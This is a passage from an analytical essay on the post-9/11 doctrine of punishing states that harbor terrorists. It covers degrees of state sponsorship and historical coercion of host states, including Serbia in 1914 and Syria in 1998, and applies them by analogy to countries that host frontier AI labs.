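# The Post-9/11 Harboring Doctrine and States That Host AI Labs

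## What the United States declared in 2001

On the evening of the 11 September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush promised in his *Address to the Nation on the Terrorist Attacks* (2001) that the United States would draw no distinction between "the terrorists who committed these acts and those who harbor them." The harboring doctrine developed from that sentence. It is the principle that a state that shelters terrorists shares their guilt, and that the United States may punish it as it punishes them.

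The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. The attackers belonged to al Qaeda, an Islamist network under Osama bin Laden that trained its recruits in Afghanistan and was protected by the Taliban, the movement that then ruled most of the country. American forces began operations in Afghanistan on 7 October, and the Taliban regime fell within about two months. The United States still applied the doctrine in February 2020, when it negotiated its withdrawal from the war and again made the Taliban promise not to harbor terrorists who target the United States, as *U.S. Withdraws from Afghanistan as the Taliban Take Control* (2021) recounts.

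The idea of holding governments accountable for terrorists predated 2001, and the State Department already kept a list of state sponsors. Bush's new claim was that governments harboring terrorists deserved the same treatment as the terrorists themselves. Earlier presidents had tried to keep terrorism at tolerable levels through limited or "proportionate" responses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Broad New U.S. Strategy Emerging to Fight Terror*. *America's Post-9/11 Grand Strategy* (Fatur, 2012) describes the usual pattern as police work against the perpetrators, with occasional military strikes on those responsible. After al Qaeda bombed two American embassies in 1998, President Bill Clinton fired cruise missiles at its training camps in Afghanistan but did not target the government that allowed them. Under Bush's declaration, such governments could be targets too. The principle became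 known as the Bush Doctrine, according to *George W. Bush's Address to the Nation on September 11, 2001* in the reference work *Milestone Documents in American History* (2008), though writers soon extended the name to cover pre-emptive war as well.

### Who wrote it, and what they decided that night

Several people contributed to the address. Lanier, Lewis and Zawacki, in *9/11: An Address to the Nation*, quote the memoir of Karen Hughes, Bush's counselor, who remembered a chaotic office. She recalled that the president phoned in his thoughts, the speechwriters sent a draft, and National Security Adviser Condoleezza Rice and her deputy, Stephen Hadley, had policy points to add. The surviving pages carry Bush's edits in black marker and Hughes's in blue pen. The chief speechwriter, Michael Gerson, never reached the White House. He recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Mike Gerson* that he sat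 in his car near the burning Pentagon, writing down ideas and sending them to Hughes, who "eventually organized the whole thing." None of these accounts identifies who chose the word "harbor."

What followed the broadcast is better documented. *Wartime*, the tenth chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, describes a small meeting of top advisers afterward. Bush told them that the United States would punish both the perpetrators and those who had harbored them. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld urged the group to think broadly about who that might be, and named Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya, Sudan and Iran. He also wondered aloud how much evidence the United States would need against such countries. The Commission reports no answer. Bush had therefore decided that night to punish hosts, but which countries counted as hosts and how much proof was needed were still undecided. On 25 October, with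 the war under way, he signed a directive that made the principle formal policy.

### The wording in four texts

In the address, Bush used "harbor" without specifying whether a host must know about the terrorists or help them. The verb arguably implies some knowledge, since people do not ordinarily harbor a fugitive by accident. The Defense Department's news service read it roughly that way the same day. Rhem (2001), in *Bush: No Distinction Between Attackers and Those Who Harbor Them*, presented the speech as a warning to countries that "turn a blind eye" to terrorists within their borders, which is still far short of helping them. Bush also made no explicit threat of force against hosts. His sentence about harboring comes straight after a line about intelligence and police agencies bringing the guilty to justice, although he spoke of a "war against terrorism" a few lines later.

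Within a week, Congress passed the *Authorization for Use of Military Force* (2001), which allowed the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against any nation, organization or person that he "determines" planned, authorized, committed or aided the attacks, "or harbored such organizations or persons." Harboring is an alternative to aiding, so a host need not have helped with the attacks, and the text does not require it to have known about them. The president alone decides whether it harbored those responsible. The clause covers only those who sheltered the people behind the September attacks, so a state that shelters some other group is not covered.

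Congress set that limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (2007) reprints the draft that the White House sent to Congress on 12 September. The draft already contained the word "harbored", but taken literally, it covered nations that had harbored the attacks. Congress moved the word so that it applied to the attackers. It also removed a much broader power to use force to "deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression." Key members objected to that phrase because it would have let the president fight any country or group without returning to Congress. The narrower text passed the Senate 98 to 0 and the House 420 to 1. The Service's summary describes the law as reaching those who directly aided or materially supported the attacks, which is narrower than the enacted text, because a government that sheltered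 al Qaeda but gave the plot no support could still fall under the clause.

On 20 September Bush widened the principle again in a speech to Congress. In the *Address on the U.S. Response to the Attacks of September 11* (2001), he promised to pursue nations that provide "aid or safe haven to terrorism", and said that any nation that "continues to harbor or support terrorism" would be regarded as "a hostile regime." The principle now covered terrorism in general, whereas nine days earlier it had covered "these acts". Safe haven was enough without aid, and Bush again set no test of knowledge. "Hostile regime" is a political label with no fixed penalty. Bush spelled out a consequence only for the Taliban, who would hand over the terrorists or "share in their fate". He also accused the Taliban of much more than providing shelter: "By aiding and abetting murder, the Taliban regime is committing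 murder." This is how criminal law reasons about accomplices, who normally have to know what they are helping with.

Max (2001), in *The Making of the Speech*, reports that the draft covered any nation that "harbors or supports" terrorism until an official of the National Security Council asked about Syria. The word "continues" was added to give Syria, in another official's phrase, "another chance to straighten up and fly right." Although made with one country in mind, the change meant that every government would be judged by its conduct from that day on, not by its past harboring of terrorists.

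The White House added the word "knowingly" a year later. The third chapter of *The National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2002), *Strengthen Alliances to Defeat Global Terrorism*, repeats the refusal to distinguish terrorists from "those who knowingly harbor or provide aid to them." None of the three 2001 texts uses the word, and Bush's covering letter to the Strategy omits it when promising to hold to account nations "compromised by terror, including those who harbor terrorists". Still, there is some reason to think the qualifier was deliberate. The same chapter offers help to governments that find the fight against terrorism "beyond their capacities", and the letter describes Afghanistan as a weak state. On this reading, a government that knowingly sheltered terrorists would share their guilt, while one that was merely unable to cope would get assistance. The chapter's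 promise of pre-emptive action concerns the terrorists themselves. For states, the White House wrote of "convincing or compelling" them to accept their responsibilities, which leaves room for force without naming it.

The mere presence of terrorists could hardly have been enough to make a state a harborer. Bush told Congress that thousands of terrorists were at large in more than 60 countries, and the Strategy puts some of their cells in North America, so a rule that condemned every state with terrorists on its soil would have condemned the United States. Something else must distinguish a harborer from an unlucky country, and the texts of 2001 leave it to the president to decide what.

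### The argument in full

Stated with all its steps, the case for punishing a host state (the state on whose territory the group operates) has five conditions:

1. A private group has done a grave wrong to another state.
2. The host knows about the group and what it does.
3. The host has the capacity to stop it.
4. The injured state has asked the host to act, and the host has refused.
5. The injured state may therefore penalize the host as if the host had committed the wrong itself.

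The fifth step is the conclusion, and the other four are its premises. The middle three matter most to whether a government is morally responsible, because one that did not know, could not act, or never had the chance to comply has a decent answer to the charge that it shares the guilt. The official texts mostly go straight from the first step to the last.

| Text | Wrong | Knowledge | Capacity | Refusal | Penalty |
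|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush, 11 September 2001 | The day's attacks | Absent | Absent | Absent | Same treatment as the terrorists, unspecified |
| U.S. Congress, 18 September 2001 | The same attacks | Absent | Absent | Absent | Military force, if the president so determines |
| Bush, 20 September 2001 (general rule) | Terrorism | Absent | Absent | Hinted at in "continues" | Status of "hostile regime" |
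| The White House, September 2002 | Terrorism | Present once | Only as a reason to offer help | Absent | Same treatment; "compelling" |

A state's capacity to act against terrorists has the least support as a condition in the US statements. Even in 2002, the United States cited a lack of capacity as a reason to give aid, but never as a limit on punishment. The Taliban case comes closest to the full form of the doctrine, since Bush issued demands and waited for an answer, but he did this with one government and did not make it part of the rule.

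Some of this looseness was intentional. Max reports that Bush's advisers wanted flexible language in the 20 September speech, with no pledge to spare Kabul or Baghdad. A vague threat can also be useful because a government that cannot tell which actions are safe may avoid any that seem risky. The drawback is that the state making the threat also decides, case by case, whom it covers.

### Threats against hosts, and threats against weapons

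In the study of coercion, deterrence is a threat meant to prevent an act, such as sheltering terrorists. Compellence is a threat meant to make someone act or stop acting, such as by closing the camps and handing over bin Laden. The address of 11 September was mostly deterrence, directed at every government. The demands on the Taliban were compellence, and the phrase "continues to harbor" has elements of both.

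The purpose of threatening a host state is deterrence. The White House argued in the 2002 Strategy that ordinary deterrence fails against terrorists who seek martyrdom and whose "most potent protection is statelessness." The harboring doctrine depends on the presumption that the host government, unlike these terrorists, wants to stay in power. Because the host also has a capital that can be bombed, it may respond to a threat that would not deter the terrorists.

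Yet in the Strategy's fifth chapter, the White House argued that the threat of retaliation was less likely to restrain "rogue states", because their leaders take risks with their people's lives. It defined these states partly by their sponsorship of terrorism and partly by their pursuit of weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, biological and chemical arms). They might use such weapons themselves, and they have terrorist clients. The older law of pre-emption allowed a state to strike first when it could see an enemy's armies mobilizing, but these weapons are easy to hide and can arrive without warning. The White House concluded that it had to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" and act first if necessary, even without knowing when or where an attack would come. It added that it would not use force in every case and that nobody should use pre-emption as a pretext for aggression.

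Harboring plays a different part in this reasoning. In 2001 the United States said it would hold a host responsible for a wrong its guests had already done. By 2002 it treated a government's ties to terrorists as evidence of what that government might later do with weapons it might not yet have, so the first of the five conditions had become a prediction. Pre-emption, which Congress had cut from the Authorization in September 2001, had returned as declared policy.

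Administration officials had Iraq in mind from the start. The 9/11 Commission's *Wartime* cites notes from the afternoon of the attacks that record Rumsfeld's instinct to hit the Iraqi leader, Saddam Hussein, at the same time as bin Laden. A Defense Department paper for the war council of 15 and 16 September listed al Qaeda, the Taliban and Iraq as the first targets, citing Iraq's record of involvement in terrorism and its interest in weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld's deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote on 17 September that even a 10 percent chance that Iraq was responsible for the attacks would justify giving that threat top priority, and he put the odds far higher. The next day the White House counterterrorism office reported that it had found no "compelling case" that Iraq had planned or carried out the attacks. It had only anecdotal evidence linking Iraq to al Qaeda and no confirmed report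 that the two had cooperated on unconventional weapons. Bush chose to attack Afghanistan first but asked for plans in case Iraq turned out to be involved.

The evidence that Iraq was involved in the attacks was thin, and officials knew it within a week. The argument that linked terrorism to weapons did not need that evidence. In January 2002 Bush grouped Iraq with Iran and North Korea as an "axis of evil" and promised to stop regimes that sponsor terror from threatening America with the world's most destructive weapons. When the Strategy appeared that September, PBS NewsHour's *White House Sends National Security Strategy to Congress* (2002) described its doctrine as support for the campaign for possible pre-emptive action against Saddam Hussein. The Strategy does name Iraq, but for its weapons programs. Congress returned to the language of harboring in the preamble to the *Authorization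 for Use of Military Force Against Iraq Resolution of 2002*, where it said that al Qaeda members were known to be in Iraq and that Iraq continued to aid and harbor other terrorist organizations. By the time American-led forces invaded in March 2003, harboring was a supporting charge, and Bush's stated legal ground was Iraq's breach of United Nations disarmament resolutions. Fatur, an Air Force officer critical of the whole strategy, argues that Bush made room for the Iraq war by deciding to fight terrorism and its sponsors in general, when the known enemy was al Qaeda. The doctrine's wording seems to support this, since without a test of knowledge, capacity or refusal it could not have ruled Iraq out.

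### Why the question arises for AI

A frontier AI lab is a company or institute that trains the most capable general AI models, which can write, program and reason across many subjects. Most are private firms, and they work in a few countries, chiefly the United States and China. Other governments may come to see these models as a threat, because someone could misuse them or the labs could lose control of them. Such a government would face a private organization in another country, protected by a state that knows what the organization does and could probably stop it.

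## Degrees of state involvement with armed groups

The texts of 2001 left the president to decide what separates a country that harbors terrorists from one that merely has them in it. Daniel Byman, a political scientist at Georgetown University who served as a consultant to the 9/11 Commission, gives a more systematic answer in *Deadly Connections* (2005). He places governments on two scales: how far their policy favors an armed group, and how much capacity they have to help or suppress it. Combining those scales with what the government knows gives five grades of involvement.

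| Grade | What the state does | What it knows | What it could do | Clear case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Orders the operation or picks the victims | The plan itself | Call it off | Iraq and Iran, which used terrorists to kill dissidents abroad |
| Active sponsorship | Deliberately gives money, arms, training or a haven | Whom it is helping, and broadly why | Cut off the help | Libya, which armed the Irish Republican Army (IRA) against British rule in Northern Ireland |
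| Passive sponsorship | Gives nothing itself, but lets the group raise money, recruit or shelter | That the group is benefiting | Stop it, or build the means to | Saudi Arabia, which left al Qaeda's fundraisers largely alone before 2001 |
| Toleration | Leaves a known activity alone, whatever the motive | That the activity is going on | Usually something, perhaps at a high price | The United States, which let a front for the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an Iranian opposition group, lobby there until 1997 |
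| Inability | Tries to stop the group and fails | Often a good deal | Little | Uzbekistan, which fought its Islamist insurgents ferociously but with limited means |

Byman draws the lines differently, listing six types: four kinds of active supporter, who differ in commitment and means, then passive supporters and unwilling hosts. He counts direction as active support and often uses toleration and passive support interchangeably. Direction deserves its own row because a government that picks the victims is using the group as a weapon. Byman excludes attacks by a government's own agents, such as Libya's 1986 bombing of a Berlin discothèque, because he regards them as covert acts of war rather than sponsorship. Toleration is worth separating from passive support because a government may leave a group alone out of fear, or out of respect for its own free speech laws, without wishing the group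 well.

Byman did the most to define passive sponsorship. In *Passive Sponsors of Terrorism*, Byman (2005) calls a regime guilty of it if the regime knowingly lets a terrorist group flourish without directly aiding it. He excludes governments that fight terrorists and fail, as Spain did with Basque separatists, and governments that are unaware of the group's activities, as he thinks Indonesia was of al Qaeda's before 2001. He also excludes governments that want to act but lack the capacity, unless the government "has chosen not to develop this capacity". This exception prevents a state from using a weakness it chose to excuse its inaction, but it is hard to apply because almost any poor state could have spent more on its police.

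### Where "harbor" falls on the scale

Byman's two main definitions, of active and passive sponsorship, both include shelter. An active sponsor may decide to provide a sanctuary, while a passive sponsor may let a group keep one it has found for itself. A group's presence on a state's territory therefore does not establish how involved the state is. An American official could have said that both Afghanistan and Somalia harbored terrorists. The Taliban were active sponsors because they gave al Qaeda a haven, out of ideological sympathy and to gain an ally in a civil war, though they were poor and had little else to offer. Al Qaeda was also active in Somalia, where the government was far too weak to confront it.

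Harboring an armed group also takes much less capacity than shutting down its haven. Byman points out that a regime needs only territory to offer a haven, but may need a serious army to close one.

At the other end of the scale, the word "harbor" leaves out states that it should cover. A government can arm and direct a group based in another country without harboring it. "Harbor" classifies states by where the group is, which is only loosely related to how deeply each government is involved. When Bush said "harbor or support" on 20 September, he included states that sponsor groups abroad but did not exclude states that are powerless to stop the groups they host.

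### Grotius on toleration and refuge

The idea that a ruler can share in a crime by letting it happen is much older than the doctrine. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius (1625) set it out in "On the Communication of Punishment", a chapter in the second book of *The Rights of War and Peace*. He starts from the rule that a community does not answer for what its individual members do, any more than a father answers for what his children do. But two kinds of conduct can make the ruler answerable.

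For Grotius, one way a ruler becomes an accessory to a crime is forbearance, which means knowing of the crime and neither forbidding nor punishing it "when he is both able and bound to do so". Grotius requires both knowledge and power. A master is therefore not guilty of what a slave does after breaking free of his control, even if he knows about it, and parents who could have prevented a child's misconduct are not guilty if they knew nothing of it.

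The other is refuge. States do not usually let foreign soldiers in to punish an offender, so the ruler of the place where he is must punish or surrender him once the injured state complains. Grotius also allows the ruler to take the lesser step of ordering the offender out. His example is King Perseus of Macedon, who claimed that he had the men who tried to kill King Eumenes hunted for and banished forever as soon as he learned they were in his kingdom. Grotius holds that asylum protects people who suffer undeserved persecution, not those who have committed crimes "injurious to mankind".

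Grotius had all four premises of the full harboring argument: a grave wrong, knowledge, capacity, and a request that the host refuses. But he reached a different conclusion. He writes that accomplices are punished for their own guilt, not for the guilt of others. A host that looked away may therefore deserve a penalty, but its size should depend on what the host did. He also notes that rulers commonly made an exception for robbers and pirates who had become formidable, because they thought it wiser to leave them alone than to drive them to worse acts.

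### Why governments look away

Byman compared Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and the United States and found three reasons for passive sponsorship, which often work together. The first is sympathy at home. Even one well-organized constituency can make a crackdown too politically damaging, and donors to a cause such as Irish independence or the defense of Islam tend to ask few questions about where the money goes. The second is the host's belief that the group threatens somebody else. The third is that inaction does the host little harm. It is much less visible than a shipment of arms, so foreign governments rarely complain until one of them makes it a major issue. Inaction can even help the host, as when al Qaeda trained fighters for Kashmir, which suited Pakistan in its conflict with India.

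Lack of capacity also plays a part, but Byman treats it as partly a result of the other three factors, since governments do not train financial investigators for a problem they do not think they have. He chose three cases in which support later declined, so they are weak evidence about hosts whose support continues.

### Irish republican fundraising in the United States

The American case is awkward for a government that later promised to make no distinction between terrorists and their hosts. From 1969, when the modern conflict in Northern Ireland began, sympathizers in the United States sent money and weapons to the IRA. The best-known organization, the Irish Northern Aid Committee (Noraid), raised $3–5 million. Much of its help was indirect. In the 1970s it supported the families of IRA prisoners, which freed almost £200,000 a year for arms. Less public networks bought several hundred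 guns a year for a force that averaged perhaps 500 full-time fighters in the 1970s and fewer later. Noraid also found new identities and jobs for IRA fugitives, so the United States was a refuge in Grotius's sense as well as a source of funds.

The US government did little about it, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) ignored IRA activity for part of the 1970s. All three of Byman's reasons applied: more than 40 million Americans claimed some Irish descent, the IRA was no danger to the United States, and for years inaction caused little diplomatic trouble. This was passive sponsorship on the scale, at least until the early 1980s.

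Some of the obstacles were legal. American law allowed people to collect money for widows and other dependents, and attempts to stop the collections raised free speech objections. One judge refused to extradite an IRA member who had killed a British soldier, because the law exempted political offenses. Byman counts such limits as a lack of capacity, but they are a weaker excuse than a lack of soldiers, since a state can change its own laws. The United States did so in 1986, when President Ronald Reagan helped win Senate approval for a treaty with Britain that stopped suspects from passing off violent acts as political offenses.

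Britain got that result through repeated requests. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher made the IRA a central issue in Britain's close alliance with the United States, and British officials appealed directly to Irish Americans, helped by the Irish Republic's condemnation of the IRA. The United States began denying visas to prominent republicans in the mid-1970s and arrested members of a leading gun-running network in the early 1980s. By the mid-1980s, large-scale arms buying in America had collapsed, and the IRA turned to Libya instead. Whether the United States met the fourth condition, refusal, depends on the year. In the 1970s, a British official could fairly have said that it did. Force was never a realistic option, because Britain needed American cooperation on too many other matters.

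### Iran, Lebanon and Hezbollah

Hezbollah is a Shia Muslim party in Lebanon with its own armed force. One state sponsors it and another hosts it, and neither state fits neatly into a single row of the table.

Byman (2005), in *Confronting Passive Sponsors of Terrorism*, a Brookings Institution paper, writes that Iran armed, trained and organized Hezbollah and "at times directed" it. That puts Iran in the second grade throughout and in the first for some operations. An outsider would have to know who ordered a given attack to know which grade applies to it. The grade also varies with the group. Iran kept up ties with radical Shia groups in the Persian Gulf but did little to advance their cause after a 1996 bombing in Saudi Arabia. Byman also found differences within the government, where many reformists did not appear to support such groups, while parts of the security services stayed in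 touch with them.

Lebanon is the host, and its position is harder to judge. Byman classes the Lebanon of the early 1970s as a victim because it tried to crush the Palestinian armed groups on its soil and failed. The present government is also trying to restrain an armed group, Hezbollah. In March 2026 it banned Hezbollah's military and security activities, and Prime Minister Nawaf Salam has refused to reverse the ban, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Lebanese PM Calls Hezbollah Protesters’ Insult to Taif Agreement ‘High Treason’* (2026). On 1 December the cabinet sent a case about a Hezbollah explosives shipment to a state-security court whose verdicts cannot be appealed. *Lebanon's Hezbollah Showdown Moves From the Cabinet to the Street* (Cruise, 2026) reports that the authorities had never before taken such a step against Hezbollah, and that its supporters responded by blocking roads for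 four days.

Yet the army has avoided a direct confrontation. It has fewer than 80,000 personnel, on about 30 percent of their pre-2019 wages, and analysts disagree about whether it would obey an order to confront Hezbollah, as Cruise notes. If the army would lose or refuse to fight, Lebanon belongs in the lowest grade. If it could win but the government fears a civil war, the government is tolerating Hezbollah, much as rulers once tolerated powerful pirates. Outsiders cannot tell which is true because the army has not tried. A June 2026 agreement between Israel and Lebanon ties Israel's phased withdrawal from Lebanon to Hezbollah's disarmament, and Cornwell and Gebeily (2026) report in *UK, Italy among states considered to verify Hezbollah disarmament, sources say* that foreign troops may go in to check progress. Inspectors could not give the government the capacity it lacks, but they could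 reduce the uncertainty by checking whether it uses the capacity it has.

### Should every grade carry the same penalty?

The main argument for treating the grades alike is that governments can deny their involvement. If only active sponsors face punishment, a government that wants to help a group will do it through charities, private donors or retired officers, and then claim ignorance. There is some evidence for this. Byman writes that much of Pakistan's support for groups fighting in Kashmir became more covert after September 2001. In *Reconceptualizing International Law After 9/11*, Proulx (2010) argues that proxies, the internet and the cell structure of terrorist groups often make a government's role hard to detect. He proposes rules inspired by strict liability, the legal principle that someone can be responsible for harm without proof of fault.

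A second argument is that victims may suffer as much from a host's inaction as from its help. Byman claims that inaction by states such as Germany, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia did at least as much as the Afghan haven to make the September 11 attacks possible, and he repeats the claim in *Passive sponsors of terrorism* (online edition, 2012), a chapter of *Deadly Connections*. The claim is probably too strong, since he writes in the book's introduction that al Qaeda would have found an operation on that scale far more difficult without Afghanistan, and Germany is a passive sponsor under his definition only if its government knew what was going on. His milder statement in the chapter, that a failure to act can be "almost as damning" as supporting the wrong side, is easier to accept.

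An opposing principle, which goes back to Grotius, is that blame should follow knowledge and capacity. In *Terrorism, State Responsibility, and the Use of Military Force*, Travalio and Altenburg (2003) argue that the law should permit more forceful responses to terrorism and that a state breaks its obligations merely by acquiescing in it. Even they accept that no state can monitor everything on its soil. If states were responsible for all of it, Colombia might have to answer for its drug traffickers and Russia for its mafia.

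Varga (2020), in *Establishing state responsibility in the absence of effective government*, describes how international tribunals around 1900 came close to treating states and private criminals equally. They often treated a state's failure to prevent or punish a private crime as complicity in it, and set damages by the harm the criminal had done. They gradually gave this up after a 1925 case about Mexico's failure to catch a murderer. Varga thinks courts now risk understating a state's role if they find that it failed in its duty to protect, and overstating it if they treat the private act as the state's own. She wants a separate rule on complicity for the cases in between.

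Equal penalties also create bad incentives. If a passive sponsor faces the same punishment as an active one, it has less reason to stay passive, and Byman warns that a regime under foreign pressure may embrace the radicals to shore up its support at home. A government that cuts back its help also gets no credit. Byman gives the example of Sudan, which by 2005 no longer worked closely with radical groups against Western targets, though the United States kept it in the same category as before. The same tools also don't work on both active and passive sponsors. Most passive sponsors he studied were allies of the state that wanted them to change, and bombing them would have increased public support for the terrorists. He recommends embarrassing passive sponsors first, then imposing symbolic penalties such as travel bans, and then heavier sanctions if those fail. Governments that start to cooperate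 should receive training and equipment, he argues.

The deniability argument seems to give other states good reason to distrust a host that pleads ignorance, and perhaps to make it explain itself. But it does not seem to show that, once the facts are known, a government that looked away deserves the same punishment as one that supplied the explosives. Byman suggests a way to respect both points. He would count inaction as a form of support, presume that governments must do all they can, and put states that refuse to act in a formal category with its own economic and diplomatic penalties. A government could then no longer escape penalties by moving from active to passive help. The proposal is much less useful for a host like Lebanon, where the dispute is over how much the government can do.

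## Pressure on host states before 2001

Britain had to rely on persuasion to get the United States to act against the IRA. Governments with weaker neighbors have often used threats instead, and did so long before Bush announced his principle. In her MIT doctoral thesis, Fraiman (2014) calls this practice "transitive compellence", because the threatening state coerces the host to stop someone else. She studied Israeli and Turkish pressure on neighboring territories and found that it sometimes worked and sometimes backfired.

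### The host's choice

Fraiman explains the difference by what it costs the host to comply. Part of the cost lies in foreign policy, since the group may be useful against a rival. The rest is domestic, because a government that moves against an armed group on its own soil risks a long political or military conflict with it. If those two costs go on one side and the threatened punishment on the other, the host gives the group up when

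p × C > V + A

Here p is the probability that the threatening state will carry out its threat if the host refuses, and C is the host's loss from the punishment. V is the group's value to the host, and A is the host's loss from acting against the group. All four are the host's own estimates, so it can give in to a bluff or defy a serious threat.

A threat gives the host a reason to comply only if compliance makes punishment less likely. A host that expects an attack whatever it does has little to gain by complying, so p should be the chance of punishment after a refusal minus the chance after compliance.

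The numbers in this example are invented. An attack would do the host 100 units of harm, and the group is worth 15 units to it.

| Situation | Chance of attack if it refuses | Chance if it complies | Expected penalty avoided | Value of group + cost of acting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong host, credible threat | 40% | 0% | 40 | 15 + 10 = 25 | Gives the group up |
| The same host with a powerful ally | 20% | 0% | 20 | 25 | Keeps it |
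| Weak host that fears civil war | 40% | 0% | 40 | 15 + 50 = 65 | Keeps it |
| Strong host, attack likely either way | 40% | 30% | 10 | 25 | Keeps it |

The strong host complies once refusal raises the chance of attack by more than 25 percentage points. The weak host would comply only if refusal raised it by more than 65 points, even though it values the group no more than the strong host does.

*Triadic Coercion*, Pearlman and Atzili's study of Israel's pressure on its neighbors since 1949, mainly argues that threats against a host can succeed only if its regime is strong enough to act, even though military planners usually prefer a weak opponent. In the early 1950s Israel retaliated against Egyptian state targets for Palestinian raids across the border. Two successive Egyptian governments wanted the raids to stop but lacked the police and the authority in Gaza to stop them. After the Suez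 War of 1956, President Gamal Abdel Nasser had a much stronger regime, and Egypt prevented the attacks. The example fits the theory, but the war had also shown Nasser how badly Israel could hurt him, so it doesn't isolate the effect of regime strength.

The host's third option is to pretend to comply. In *The Enforcement Problem in Coercive Bargaining*, Schultz (2010) models disputes over a policy that one state can change secretly, such as support for rebels. When the danger is high, a host can promise to end its support, then resume it once the danger passes. Schultz concludes that agreements to limit support for rebels are unlikely to reduce violence between states unless they come with concessions or monitoring.

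### Serbia in July 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb nationalist killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, in Sarajevo. Elements of the Serbian state had helped to arm the plotters, although the Serbian prime minister had only weak control over his security services. On 23 July Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept a list of demands. In *The Austro-Hungarian Ultimatum to Serbia*, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, Berchtold (1914), began by reminding Serbia that it had promised in 1909 to drop its opposition to the annexation of Bosnia. He demanded that Serbia disown the movement to unite the southern Slavs, purge anti-Austrian agitators from its army and civil service, and let Austro-Hungarian officials investigate on its soil. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, said he had never seen one state send another a document "of so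 formidable a character" (*Austrian Ultimatum to Serbia, 23 July 1914*).

Serbia accepted almost all of Austria-Hungary's demands. According to Milestone Documents' *Austro-Hungarian Ultimatum to Serbia and the Serbian Reply*, it rejected only the demand for foreign investigators, while offering to cooperate in other ways. The prime minister, Pashitch (1914), told Serbia's legations that he had handed over the reply at 5:45 p.m. on 25 July, 15 minutes before the deadline. By the time he returned to his ministry, the Austro-Hungarian envoy had sent a note rejecting the reply and saying he would leave Belgrade that evening. Austria-Hungary declared war three days later.

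Serbia's near-total compliance failed to prevent war because Vienna did not want compliance. *The ultimatum*, an account on a website about Habsburg history, concludes that the Austro-Hungarian government tried to make its terms as unacceptable as possible. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organization, explains that an attack without warning would have made Serbia look like a victim, while an ultimatum put the burden of avoiding war on Belgrade. This case is the last row of the table. If Serbia had accepted the investigators too, Vienna might well have found another ground for war.

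Serbia also had a powerful ally in Russia. In the table, an ally protects the host by making an attack less likely, and Vienna did fear Russia. But on 5 July the German emperor, Wilhelm II, promised to support Austria-Hungary if Russia came to Serbia's aid, which removed much of the restraint. Russian backing may have made Serbia's reply on the investigators firmer, but it did not prevent the attack. It helped to turn the punishment of one host into a war among the great powers, which Austria-Hungary did not survive. The inequality leaves this out because it includes only what the host would lose. A government that threatens a host with a strong ally must also consider what its own side would lose by carrying out the threat.

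### Syria in October 1998

Turkey's threat against Syria is probably the clearest example of successful pressure on a host state. The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), a Kurdish separatist group, began cross-border attacks on Turkey in 1984. Its leader, Abdullah Öcalan, lived in Damascus, though Syria denied it. The Turkish government estimated that more than 35,000 people had died in the fighting by late 1997.

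Turkey had tried for years to make Syria stop supporting the PKK. In 1987 it guaranteed Syria 500 cubic meters of water a second down the Euphrates in return for promises about terrorism. Turkey mostly kept its side of the deal, but Syria went on supporting the PKK. Similar agreements followed in 1992 and 1993, according to an analysis that the Washington Institute, a research organization on Middle East policy, published while Öcalan was seeking asylum in Italy. After each agreement the support fell for a time and then recovered. The water deal is evidence against the hope that concessions alone will solve Schultz's problem. Threats had not worked either. In November 1993, eight years before Bush offered the world much the same choice, Turkey's prime minister, Tansu Çiller, warned Syria and three other neighbors to show whether they were friends. The Los Angeles Times' *Turkey Warns Neighbors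 to Rein In Kurds* (1993) quotes her as adding, "There is no in-between."

The 1998 threat was more serious. In late September the head of the Turkish armed forces accused Syria of waging "undeclared war", and press reports, never confirmed, spoke of 10,000 extra troops on the border. On 1 October President Süleyman Demirel announced that Turkey reserved the right to retaliate and was "at the end of our patience" (translated in Institut Kurde's *Threatened with War, Syria Expulses Öcalan and Signs a Security Agreement*). The Turkish Foreign Ministry's *We will carefully monitor the implementation by Syria of their commitments* (1998) includes Turkey's written demands as an annex. Turkey demanded that Syria stop providing camps, arms, papers and transit, prosecute PKK members, and extradite Öcalan. If Syria did not comply, Turkey reserved its right of self-defense, and it would demand compensation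 for lives and property in any case. It noted that it had sent Syria the same views in January 1996 and that its warnings had "fallen on deaf ears". Turkey's case comes close to all five conditions of the harboring argument. It leaves only capacity unstated, and nobody doubted that President Hafez al-Assad's police state was able to find Öcalan in Damascus.

Syria's side of the calculation is unusually well documented. Al Majalla's *The story behind Abdullah Öcalan's high-profile exit from Syria* draws on the papers of Abdulhalim Khaddam, then the Syrian vice president. Syria had used Öcalan as a bargaining counter, hoping to trade him for a share of the Euphrates and an end to Turkish support for the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement opposed to Assad. But Khaddam wrote that running the risk of war for Öcalan's sake "made no sense". He told Öcalan that strikes on the oil installations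 would paralyze Syria and that people would go hungry if Turkey hit the wheat farms. The army was facing Israel, far from the Turkish border. Öcalan was also easy to remove, since he was a foreigner watched by the security services. He agreed to go when Khaddam met him on 6 October and left for Greece two days later.

These are the recollections of one participant, who later broke with the Assad family and says he had favored expulsion all along. In July 1996 Khaddam had persuaded Öcalan to leave, but Öcalan stayed and Syria let the matter drop. This account suggests that by 1998 an attack had become more likely, while the group's usefulness to Syria had hardly changed. According to the Washington Institute, Turkey by then had close military ties with Israel and about 200 F-16 fighters, against Syria's 40 or so modern combat aircraft. Syria had also lost the Soviet Union, which used to arm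 it on easy terms. On 5 and 6 October the American and British embassies warned Syria that the danger was serious, and President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt, who was mediating, brought the same message from Ankara.

On 20 October the two governments signed minutes in the Turkish city of Adana. Syria recognized the PKK as a terrorist organization, banned its activities, and promised never to let Öcalan return. The two sides set up a telephone line between their security chiefs and agreed to post special representatives in each other's country. Turkey did not get everything it wanted, because Syria expelled Öcalan without handing him over and promised only to consider a broader system of monitoring. Syria had always denied that Öcalan was there, so extraditing him would have been hard. Khaddam refused even to help arrange his journey, saying that Syria would lose credibility if it did.

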